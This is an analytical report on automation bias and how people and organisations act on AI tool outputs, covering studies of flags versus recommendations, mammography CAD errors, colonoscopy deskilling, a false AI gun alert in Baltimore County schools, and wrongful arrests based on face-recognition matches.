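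**The regulator's decision.** In a proposed rule in October 2024, the Federal Railroad Administration (2024) had said that geometry measurement was not a substitute for visual inspection. On 5 December 2025 it granted part of AAR's request. In its decision letter, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) allowed railroads to cut visual inspections to once a week, for five years, on these main conditions:

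- The railroad measures the geometry of the main tracks and sidings at least monthly.
- A qualified person reviews the data, and staff verify every defect on the track itself.
- The railroad protects trains from the most serious defects as soon as that review confirms them, and from other geometry defects within 24 hours.
- Geometry defects stay at or below 2 per 100 miles tested, and the more serious ones at or below 0.1. These limits are half of what AAR proposed.
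- A railroad that exceeds either limit returns to the normal inspection schedule the following week.
- Railroads report defects, missed inspections and derailments every month, and the FRA publishes the reports.

The automatic return to more inspections is a sensible safeguard, but only geometry defects trigger it. If broken rails or failing ties became more common while the geometry stayed good, railroads could keep the reduced schedule until the FRA noticed the problem in the monthly reports and intervened. The limits also apply to groups of lines that each railroad proposes. Suppose a group contains a 200-mile line with 10 defects and another 800 miles of track with 6. The first line has 5 defects per 100 miles, which is well over the limit. The whole group has only 1.6, so inspectors could still visit that line once a week. The FRA tells railroads to consider similarities in traffic and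 operations when they form groups, and lets them change the groups only once a year.

In *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026), the track workers' union BMWED counted about 3,573 defects found by people and about 454 found by automated systems in the first month of reports. It presented this ratio of nearly 8 to 1 as a rebuttal of the industry's 200 to 1. Neither ratio shows what share of the defects each method finds, because nobody knows how many there were in total. People also inspect more often than the machines do, and for many more kinds of defect, so they should find more even if the machines are better at checking track geometry. The union's report that inspectors found defects on track the equipment had already checked is more useful than either ratio. If the two methods find different defects, removing either one would mean missing some of them.

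The union also reported that BNSF had left more than 1,000 miles untested and Union Pacific more than 100. Three Union Pacific routes exceeded the limit for serious defects, and three trains derailed on its waiver territory in just over a month. Those derailments are weak evidence about the effect of fewer inspections without information on their causes or a comparison with similar track on the normal schedule.

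Outsiders had even less evidence for judging earlier programmes. BNSF had operated under its own waiver since 2021, and when it asked for an extension, the Transportation Trades Department (2025) objected that little or no performance data was available to the public. After an Amtrak train derailed near Joplin, Montana, in 2021, the NTSB concluded that automated inspection should not replace inspectors. Larsen and Titus (2025), two Democratic members of the House, cited that finding against AAR's request.

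In May 2026 a House committee voted 35 to 31 for an amendment that would require twice-weekly visual track inspections, with geometry measurement as a supplement (BMWED, 2026). *Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada* (Titus) covers main lines built for all but the lowest speeds. The full House had not debated or voted on the bill containing the amendment by early November, according to Davis (2026) in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*.

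For now the waiver remains in effect, and the FRA plans to review its first year before deciding whether to allow still fewer visual inspections. That review will depend on railroads that use the waiver to reduce inspections. Norfolk Southern's track through Altoona, Pennsylvania, came under the waiver on 2 August 2026, but the company told the Altoona Mirror that it was still doing every visual inspection there and using automated measurement only as a supplement. Two trains have derailed near the city since then. Under the FRA's terms, data from track where railroads haven't reduced visual inspections can't count as evidence that fewer inspections are safe.

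## How a displayed result changes the judgement of the person who sees it

Limiting an AI tool to descriptions does not guarantee that it stays out of the decision, because a description can also affect people's judgement. Radiologists in the PRAIM study looked at every mammogram, but they spent much less time on the ones the AI had labelled normal, even though the labels gave no advice. In experiments, a wrong recommendation often does more harm than a wrong description, but a plain mark, or the absence of one, can also mislead people.

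### Pilots with a wrong warning about ice

Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail affect the aircraft differently, and the right response to one can make the other worse. In 2001 Sarter and Schroeder tested two displays that could help pilots respond. Each of 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display, which showed what kind of icing they faced, and nine had a command display, which also recommended a response.

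Both displays helped pilots when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots with either display did worse than pilots with no aid, and those with the command display did worst. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) attributes the drop mainly to pilots who followed the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

The status display shows only that there is ice on the tail, so the pilot still has to choose a response and may notice while choosing that something doesn't fit. The command display shows which response to make, so the pilot can skip that step. The status display also did harm, probably because a pilot who believes a wrong diagnosis can choose the wrong response.

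Which display is better overall depends on how often the aid is wrong. Suppose that a command display raises the share of icing encounters handled correctly by 20 percentage points when it is right and lowers it by 30 when it is wrong, and that a status display raises it by 15 and lowers it by 10. (These figures are invented.) If the aid is wrong in a share e of encounters, the average gains are

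command display: 20(1 − e) − 30e

status display: 15(1 − e) − 10e

The two are equal at e = 0.2, so the command display is better on average if the aid is wrong less than one time in five. But the average can be misleading, because the aid's errors may be concentrated in the worst situations. Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information harmed the pilots' performance more when the type of icing was unfamiliar.

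### Eighteen experiments and a dispute

In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation, including the one on icing. They counted automation as higher if the machine did more of one stage of the work, or also took on a later stage, such as selecting an action. For each experiment they ranked the versions by degree of automation and by how well people performed, then calculated Kendall's tau to compare the two rankings. Tau is 1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and 0 if they are unrelated.

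The average was 0.51 for routine performance, when the automation worked, and −0.34 for performance after it failed and people had to take over. Wickens and colleagues call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The figures measure how consistently the rankings agreed across experiments, not how much performance changed, so −0.34 doesn't mean that people did 34% worse.

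Six of the experiments compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also helped to select an action. Their averages were 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The team concluded that the serious drawbacks begin when automation moves from analysing information to helping select an action, perhaps because people who choose their own actions keep a better grasp of the situation.

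This is the best-known numerical argument for limiting a machine to measurement, but it rests on little data. The −0.90 appears to be the average of only two experiments, both run on students by members of the team that wrote the meta-analysis. The breakdowns studied were also complete failures of the aid. An inspection AI is more likely to miss a flaw while seeming to work normally, and these correlations provide little evidence about that kind of failure.

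In one of the two experiments, Manzey and colleagues had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Some students worked without an aid. The others had one of three versions of an aid, which either only diagnosed each fault, diagnosed it and listed the steps to take, or diagnosed it and carried out the steps once the student agreed. Students had trouble returning to manual control only with the version that carried out the steps, but they checked all three versions too little, including the one that only gave a diagnosis. Limiting a tool to description may therefore preserve people's ability to take over from it without making them any better at noticing its mistakes.

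Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that the meta-analysis offers little evidence about skilled work. Only 4 of its 18 experiments used participants other than students, and one of those tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise. Another of the four tested working air traffic controllers and found no effect of the degree of automation on any measure. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the trade-off may hold for simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours.

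In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear operating crews as they carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale control room simulator. More automation improved the crews' awareness of the situation and did not make them worse at handling failures.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, conceded that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators but made five criticisms of the new experiment:

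- The failures were in the plant, such as a valve that would not close, and the aid itself kept working.
- The awareness test asked operators which readings were important. It didn't ask what the readings were.
- The operators themselves reported feeling more out of touch with the process as automation increased.
- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real effect.
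- It did not measure routine performance, so it could not reveal a trade-off.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and kept their sceptical conclusion. The first criticism matters most for measuring tools, because a crew whose aid never gives wrong information can't show how a wrong measurement affects experts. The dispute means that the meta-analysis is weak evidence about skilled inspectors, but the nuclear experiment gives no reason to think they are immune to wrong measurements.

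### The same advice as a flag or a recommendation

The pilots' command display gave them more information than the status display did, but a later experiment came closer to changing only the wording. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) recruited 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts online. Each participant read summaries of eight fictitious calls to a crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers varied the man's race and religion at random, so one participant might read about a white man and another might read the same story about an African-American man.

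Some participants had no AI, while the others saw the output of a language model. The researchers had trained one version to suggest calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men, and another to treat all groups alike. The output was either a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help", or a flag showing that the model had marked the call for risk of violence. Under the instructions, both implied the same action.

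The researchers detected no bias in the decisions participants made without AI. When the biased model made recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. Non-experts were affected at least as much. When the same model only raised flags, neither group showed a significant difference.

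The table gives odds ratios for how strongly the AI's output affected the choice of police over medical help. A ratio of 1 means no influence.

| | Clinicians | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation from the unbiased model | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Recommendation from the biased model | 2.82 | 3.82 |
| Flag from the unbiased model | 1.57 | 1.18 |
| Flag from the biased model | 0.87 | 0.99 |

If a clinician would otherwise call the police in 40% of cases, an odds ratio of 2.82 raises that to 65%, and one of 1.57 raises it to 51%. All four odds ratios for recommendations are clearly above 1, but of those for flags, only the clinicians' 1.57 is clearly above 1.

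The wording strongly affected how closely people followed the AI, but the evidence that it removed racial bias is weaker. For clinicians, the odds ratio for African-American men was 1.54 with recommendations and 1.12 with flags, but a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that chance could easily explain this gap. The gap for Muslim men, 1.49 against 0.79, is harder to attribute to chance.

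It is also unclear why clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags but not the biased model's. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model called for the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. If so, the flags were safe partly because the model's errors were easy to notice. Errors would be harder for an analyst to notice if the AI were wrong on only one scan in several hundred.

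The experiment also used eight invented calls on a web page, which is very different from a night shift with thousands of scans, where an inspector may come to trust a tool because it is nearly always right. It measured bias and did not score decisions as right or wrong. If people feel free to ignore a flag, it will also influence them less when it is right. The result is a good reason to prefer flags if a tool may have a systematic bias, but it can't show that flags are harmless in routine inspection.

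### Errors of omission and commission

Psychologists divide the errors caused by automation bias into two kinds. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the tool gave no warning, as when an inspector passes a cracked weld that the AI didn't flag. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong result, for example by rejecting a sound weld because the AI flagged it.

Errors of commission can be common even when people can check the result. Manzey and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with the life-support simulation in which the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis. In one, 21% of participants accepted it, and in the other 75% did. Participants could have checked the diagnosis by clicking on a few readings, but most of those who accepted it had skipped at least one of the readings they needed. People who had seen the aid fail during training were less likely to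 rely on it without checking.

In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found signs of three causes. Some people didn't check fully, some discounted readings that contradicted the aid, and others looked at those readings without taking them in. Requiring analysts to open every scan addresses the first cause at most.

The best evidence on errors of omission comes from breast screening with an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 British film readers 60 cases, half of them with cancer. All the readers had used the software in an earlier trial, but this time the researchers deliberately chose cases in which it did badly. Of the 30 cancers, it had marked 10 correctly, put marks only in the wrong places on 11,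 and put no marks on 9.

The readers did so poorly that the researchers gave the same cases to 19 other readers, who did not see the software's marks. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

| | Readers with marks | Readers without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the software marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers with marks only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers the software left unmarked | 21% | 46% |
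| Normal cases with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Normal cases without marks | 94% | 88% |

Readers who saw the software's output recognised fewer than half as many of the unmarked cancers as readers who did not. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the mammograms, but even without those six, readers who saw the output recognised fewer, 33% against 54%.

The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Readers with marks also did somewhat worse than the second group on cancers the software had marked correctly, where its output should have helped. That difference could be chance, or the second group could have been more willing to recall women in general. If that willingness accounted for 9 points of the 25-point difference on unmarked cancers, the missing marks would account for about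 16.

Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations. Readers may have searched an unmarked image less thoroughly, or they may have seen something doubtful and taken the lack of a mark as reassurance that it was harmless. In the second case, readers would be using the software for diagnosis, although its makers designed it only to point out places worth a look. The instructions told readers to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the marks, but this evidently did not prevent the problem.

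The readers had learned a reasonable rule, which was to treat a missing mark as a sign that a case was normal. In an earlier evaluation, the software had put about two marks on an average case, so an image with none stood out. Each set of 60 cases in the earlier trial included 6 to 11 unmarked normal cases and only 1 or 2 unmarked cancers. The new set had 18 unmarked normal cases and 9 unmarked cancers, which made the rule much less reliable, but nobody told the readers. Ten of them later filled in a questionnaire comparing the two sets. Four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful.

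The effect could make even an additional check harmful. In the weld example, suppose that an inspector reads every scan with the AI's flags on display and makes the final decision. Working alone, the inspector would miss 10 of the 100 flaws. The AI leaves 5 flaws unflagged, and the inspector alone would find 90% of these if the two made independent errors. If missing flags reduced that rate in the same proportion as in the mammogram experiment, from 46 to 21, the inspector would find only 41% of them and miss about 3. If flags made no difference to the other 95 flaws, the inspector would miss 9.5 of those, and the total would be

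2.9 + 9.5 = 12.4

missed flaws. The plant would have kept every earlier check, added a new one and ended up finding fewer flaws. To break even, the flags would have to cut the inspector's miss rate on flagged flaws from 10% to about 7.4%.

A flag plausibly helps an inspector find a flaw, since it shows where to look. In the MASAI trial, radiologists who saw marks from a modern AI found more cancers with fewer readings. A better AI also leaves fewer flaws unflagged, so an inspector who relies on its flags has fewer flaws to miss. But the inspector also has even more reason to trust an unflagged scan.

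### Who gains and who loses from marks

An average can hide these effects, because marks may help some people and hinder others. In the earlier trial of the mammogram software, 50 readers examined 180 cases, 60 of them with cancer, once with marks and once without. The trial found no significant difference. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the data according to how hard each cancer was to recognise and how good each reader was without the software.

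The software's marks raised the 44 weaker readers' chance of recognising one of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, or about 32 more correct decisions out of 1,980. They lowered the 6 best readers' chance of recognising one of the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points, or about 13 fewer correct decisions out of 90. The software had marked most of the easier cancers and missed many of the harder ones, so the pattern fits the idea that the absence of a mark reassured even skilled readers.

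The finding about the best readers is fragile because it depends on six people and the researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the data. Readers who score highest in one session have usually had some luck, and tend to do worse in the next with or without marks. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this had little effect, because readers' overall skill was not significantly related to the share of cancers they recognised. But the relation only narrowly missed significance. Readers also reversed about 28% of their decisions between the two sessions, so luck could have had a large effect on their scores.

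Even so, the reanalysis is a good reason to test a tool separately on hard cases and with expert users. If a plant introduces flags mainly to help its weaker inspectors, and only its best inspector reliably finds tight cracks, the flags could slightly improve average performance but cause the plant to miss the cracks that matter most.

More recent work also gives little reason to think that expertise protects people. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had radiologists with different levels of experience read mammograms with AI ratings, some of which were wrong. According to Inside Precision Medicine, they concluded that automation bias can make radiologists' readings less accurate. A rating gives more information than a mark because it shows how suspicious the image is, but it still doesn't prescribe a treatment.

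Warnings may slightly reduce over-reliance on detection software, but one line in a user manual is unlikely to be enough. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports a set of experiments with marked mammograms. Telling participants about the software's drawbacks made no difference at first, but a stronger warning with fuller instructions reduced over-reliance, including when cancers were less common.

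### Labels, highlights and text

People can follow a wrong description even when the same screen shows the evidence against it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) showed 169 psychology students images of invented tissue samples with dark and light cells. A sample was positive for a fictitious disease if most of its cells were a particular colour, which the researchers chose at random for each student. Half the students also saw a label from a supposed AI that read "positive" or "negative".

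The label was right for 50 of the 60 samples and wrong for the other 10, in which the colours were split 60 to 40. Students without the AI misjudged an average of 0.7 of those 10 samples, compared with 2.2 for students with it. The students with the AI had learned the rule beforehand and could see the cells, so they had the information they needed to overrule the label. They still got most of these samples right, which suggests that the label influenced their judgement without replacing it. Psychology students sorting coloured squares may be less careful than inspectors, but their images were also much simpler than those an inspector has to judge.

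Highlighting is a weaker form of description that only shows people where to look. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) tested it in simulated air traffic control, where participants watched for aircraft on course to come too close together. One form of automation highlighted aircraft that might conflict, and a more advanced form did more of the conflict detection. When the advanced form failed once, participants were worse at noticing this failure if the highlighting had also failed. The researchers concluded that people had relied too much on the highlighting to direct their attention.

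Some designs use a simple display as a safeguard against errors in a more advanced one, but the two will often fail together if they depend on the same model. For example, if an inspection AI both highlights echoes and judges whether they are cracks, an analyst may use the highlights to catch a wrong judgement. If the AI neither highlights nor judges a crack, the analyst has no such help, and may look less closely because the display shows nothing.

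The same problem can arise with documents, when someone asks a language model to find the relevant passages in a long maintenance record or scientific paper and then reads only those. Macnamara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, suggests that this could lead researchers to favour the passages a model highlights over the rest of the text. She also warns that they may wrongly believe the search was complete, for instance when the model read a paper but not its supplementary files. She proposes to test these hypotheses by randomly assigning skilled researchers to work without AI or to use it as an assistant, a judge or an independent second reader.

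The AI's role may matter because people defer more to a judge than to an assistant, even if the output is the same. Macnamara's commentary responds to an experiment in which eight language models together took less than an hour to extract data from thousands of studies, work that would have taken one person more than 6,500 hours. Their accuracy ranged from high to low depending on the kind of data. Checking every item against the original papers would use up much of the time saved, so people would be under strong pressure to check only what the models had picked out.

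Making a person formally responsible for the result may not make them rely less on the AI. Macnamara cites research in which people who felt more responsible for an outcome relied more on an algorithm's decisions. An inspector who fears blame may find it easier to defend agreeing with the AI than overruling it.

### Loss of skill

A displayed result can also affect later work that people do without the tool. An analyst may improve by learning from good flags, or may get worse by no longer practising the search that the flags make unnecessary. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this question in colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

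In late 2021, four Polish centres began using AI that points out possible growths on colonoscopy video. Researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after its introduction, between September 2021 and March 2022. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

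| | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations with at least one adenoma found | 226 | 145 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The drop of 6 percentage points means that doctors found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients in every 1,000 examinations without AI. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the 95% confidence interval for the drop ran from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The drop remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News, in an article on The Hospitalist's website, that they saw the drop in several centres and among most of the doctors.

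The result is more convincing because the centres, after introducing the AI, randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it. Doctors therefore could not lower the later rate by saving the AI for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas.

The comparison between the two periods was not randomised, though. Patients, workloads and reasons for referral can change over a winter, and adjusting for age and sex accounts for only some of those changes. The confidence interval may also be too narrow, because it matches a simple calculation that treats all 1,443 examinations as independent, although the same 19 doctors did all of them. If a few doctors performed worse that winter, the true uncertainty would be larger. The study covered only one AI system and very experienced doctors, so novices could be affected more, less or differently.

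Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Romańczyk told Rogelberg (2025), a reporter at Fortune, that the result was a surprise and that over-reliance on AI might partly explain it. A doctor who is used to having the software point out growths may watch the screen less closely when the software is off. Doctors who have done thousands of examinations seem unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like within a few months, so a change in attention is at least as plausible as lost knowledge. The difference matters because a reminder or a change of routine might restore attention, whereas a lost skill would need retraining.

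A stronger study would randomly assign some centres to get the AI and others to wait, then compare doctors' unaided detection rates in both groups before and after. A change that affected all the centres, such as a different mix of patients, would show up in the waiting group too. Researchers could test for lost knowledge separately by telling the same doctors in advance that they will have no help, then asking them to identify growths in recorded videos.

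The same risk exists in weld inspection, where the kind of practice people lose depends on how the AI is used. Inspectors who open only the 293 flagged scans in the weld example get plenty of practice at judging suspicious echoes, since about a third of those scans show a real flaw. But they get almost no practice at searching a long record in which 99 scans out of 100 are sound. If the AI is out of service during an outage, they will have to do that search themselves. Inspectors who are out of practice are also less able to notice when the AI starts missing flaws.

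People can also pick up a tool's mistakes. In a second experiment with 199 participants, Vicente and Matute removed the AI after 60 tissue samples and asked for judgements on 25 more. Participants who had worked with the AI's biased labels kept making its characteristic error. If the same happened to inspectors, some of those who had trained with an AI would miss the same flaws it does, so a plant could not rely on them alone to find those flaws by rereading the scans.

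## When an organisation acts on an AI alert without a further check

Automation bias is one reason a person might follow a wrong alert. In an organisation, an alert usually passes through several people, and each may assume that someone else has checked it. The AI's result can then determine what happens, even when a written policy leaves the decision to a person.

### A cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

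Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use software from Omnilert to search security-camera video for objects that look like guns. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), safety staff in the central office review each alert, then either cancel it or validate it and notify the police. Principals receive the same notifications, but only "for awareness purposes".

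On the evening of 20 October 2025, the software flagged a 16-year-old student holding a bag of Doritos outside Kenwood High School. The table combines the school system's timeline with the number of recipients that The Banner reported from an inquiry by Maryland's Inspector General for Education.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The alert goes to 15 people, 5 from the school system and 10 from the police |
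| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because school is over for the day |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

In WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the student said officers then pointed guns at him, ordered him to his knees and handcuffed him.

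The principal did not see at first that the alert had been cancelled. He or she had opened a link in a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in this way could make a user overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal reported noticing that text only after trying to reach safety staff and hearing from the police that the school grounds were clear.

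After the principal's call, the correction was even less likely to reach the responders in time. According to the school system, the first officer was responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". That sounds like a witness's account, but three people had looked at the images and dismissed them. The inspector general also found that the school system loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved.

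Sending the alert to so many people made this kind of mistake more likely, because any one of them could start a police response. Suppose, as an invented example, that each recipient independently has a 2% chance of overlooking a cancellation and calling the police. The chance that at least one calls is then about 6% with 3 recipients and about 26% with 15.

The superintendent said the program "did what it was supposed to do", according to Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*, and Omnilert called the alert a false positive and said its system had responded as designed. The reviewers caught the error within two minutes, so both statements are defensible up to that point, 7:06 p.m. The harm came from what people did with the alert afterwards.

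The inspector general found no sign that the software was biased, and attributed the alert to the position and movement of the student's hand. The student's grandfather still believes race played a part. The inspector general could not confirm that administrators had received the in-person training the school system described, because nobody produced attendance records. He recommended that the school system reconsider how many people receive alerts, have them view alerts in Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train staff and police twice a year. The school system accepted the recommendations and retrained all administrators in November 2025. Shortening the list of recipients looks like the most dependable of these measures, since it doesn't require a frightened person to remember a procedure.

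In November 2026 four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and several officials. They allege that the software put the probability of a gun at 90% and that Omnilert's own monitoring staff reviewed the alert before passing it on (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). No court has ruled on these claims. The school system still supports the detector, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

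The students also allege that more than 99% of alerts in the county's schools were false. The inspector general reported that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded required calling the police. At those rates, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects would reach the schools, and fewer than 4 would need a police response. Some of the rest were replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so they weren't all mistakes. But when a principal calls the police about an unreviewed alert, the police will almost never be needed.

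### Face-recognition leads that became arrests

In Baltimore County, people made the required check but its result got lost, whereas police who use face recognition have often skipped theirs. The software compares a picture of an unknown person with a database and returns the most similar faces, whether or not the right person is among them. Police policies therefore commonly treat a match as a lead that officers must corroborate.

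*Arrested by AI* (The Washington Post, 2025) examined 23 police departments with sufficiently detailed records. Fifteen had arrested people matched by facial recognition software without other evidence linking them to the crime, usually against the department's own policy. The 23 departments aren't a random sample, since most of the 75 that the newspaper identified as users provided no records or too little detail. The finding shows that the practice is widespread, but not what share of matches lead to such arrests.

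One of the people arrested was Christopher Gatlin, whom police near St. Louis accused of assaulting a security guard. The software had worked from a blurred image of a man in a hood and a surgical mask. The guard had a brain injury and told officers he remembered very little. He first pointed to another man's photograph, then chose Gatlin's after a detective prompted him. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. A judge ruled that prosecutors could not use the identification in court, and they dropped the charges.

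Robert Dillon's case in Florida shows how a lead can look like proof by the time it reaches a judge. The details are allegations from a court filing, the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026). The police department's written policy described matches as "strictly investigative leads". A sergeant at another agency reported a "93% match on facial features", and the investigator copied that phrase into the application for an arrest warrant. The figure measures how similar two images are, not the chance that they show the same person.

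A restaurant manager had told the investigator that the suspect was a regular customer. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away, and licence-plate readers had not recorded either of his vehicles in the county around the time of the crime. According to Dillon, the warrant application mentioned none of this. If so, the judge had the authority to refuse the warrant but lacked information that would have been a reason to refuse. The police deny that the match was the only basis for the arrest. Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* reports that two witnesses picked out Dillon's photograph, whereas the complaint describes one, the manager, who was busy working during the incident.

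A witness's choice is weak confirmation in such cases, because the software has already searched for someone who looks like the culprit. Suppose there is an even chance that the suspect is guilty, and that a witness would pick the real culprit from a set of photographs 80% of the time. If the witness would pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, being picked raises the chance of guilt to

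0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 89%

If the innocent suspect is a close lookalike whom the witness would pick 70% of the time, it rises only to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 53%

(These figures are invented too.) An officer who treats the second result like the first counts the software's match twice. Dillon's lawyers counted 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States by July 2026. In more than half of them, a witness had picked the wrongly matched person from photographs.

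People who pass on a match can also leave out that it came from software. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, describe the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman jailed for six months over bank frauds in Maryland. Someone on an email list of investigators ran a suspect's picture through face recognition and sent back Williams's name. A bank investigator told police in one county that the identification came from such software, but told police in two others only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams. Police in those two counties had no way to know that they needed to treat the identification with caution.

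A policy that treats a match as only a lead does little if it doesn't specify what officers must do next. Dillon's lawyers say the Florida policy didn't explain what counted as corroboration, so an officer could believe that a photo lineup was enough. Detroit adopted more specific rules in 2024, when it settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, another man wrongly arrested after a match. Its officers now need independent evidence, and can't request a warrant based only on a match and a photo lineup. Indiana has a similar law, and more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions ban police use of facial recognition altogether.

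OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026) reports that Detroit's facial recognition searches have fallen by 91% since 2023. Yu and Wessler list three wrongful arrests by Detroit police, the last in February 2023. The lack of later Detroit cases on their list is encouraging, but fewer searches alone would lead to fewer wrongful arrests, and cases can take years to emerge. Kimberlee Williams's 2021 arrest, for example, became public in 2026.

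Courts may push organisations to check AI alerts before acting on them. The Washington Post found four arrests in Florence, Kentucky, that relied on face recognition without independent corroboration. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), a federal judge refused in November 2026 to dismiss a lawsuit against a Florence detective accused of relying only on a match.

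### When disagreeing with the tool costs more than agreeing

Employers can make a tool's result decisive, even if it has no formal authority, by measuring how often staff depart from it. The best-known example is the dispute over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing or rehabilitation facility after leaving hospital. The company naviHealth, part of UnitedHealth Group, used it for patients with private Medicare plans.

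In November 2023 the news outlet STAT reported that naviHealth managers had told staff to aim to keep patients' stays within 1% of the program's estimates. Families of former patients sued that month, alleging that the company used the estimates to override doctors and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the estimates. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need.

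In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue. These two claims depend partly on whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The ruling did not establish that the company had broken this promise.

If the reported target existed, it left very little room for judgement. A hypothetical case manager might have 50 patients whose estimated stays average 20 days, or 1,000 days in total. Even if the target applied only to the total, it would allow 10 extra days across all 50 patients, and a single patient who needed two more weeks would use more than that. An estimate based on similar patients is bound to be too short for many of them. A target like this also makes the records unreliable evidence of the tool's accuracy. If staff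 end stays when the program predicts, the recorded stays will match its predictions however much care patients needed.

The families also allege that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. If that figure is right, it suggests that the first human review was poor at catching errors. The share of all denials that were wrong may be lower, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

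Staff can face similar pressure without any target. Suppose a reviewer has 60 cases in an eight-hour shift, or 8 minutes for each, and must spend another 20 minutes justifying any decision that differs from the AI's. Disagreeing in 6 cases would add two hours of work. Agreeing requires no explanation, so the easiest way to finish on time is to agree more often. Requiring reasons does discourage people from carelessly dismissing true alerts, but the imbalance would be smaller if reviewers also had to explain a random sample of the cases in which they agreed.

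Fear of blame, like paperwork, can lead people to act on an alert without checking it. A school principal who ignores an alert about a real gun will have to answer for it for years, while one who reports a false alarm can say that the system raised it.

### When waiting could cost lives

That fear is reasonable, because a delay after a true gun alert could let someone start shooting. In January 2025 a 17-year-old killed a student at Antioch High School in Nashville, where Omnilert's software was in use. An injured student alleges in a lawsuit that the software failed to identify the handgun before the shooting began. A faster response to alerts would not have helped if there was no alert, but the case shows how little time a school may have. *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025), from the Maryland Center for School Safety, describes a two-year study of ways to detect weapons in schools and report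 them rapidly to the police.

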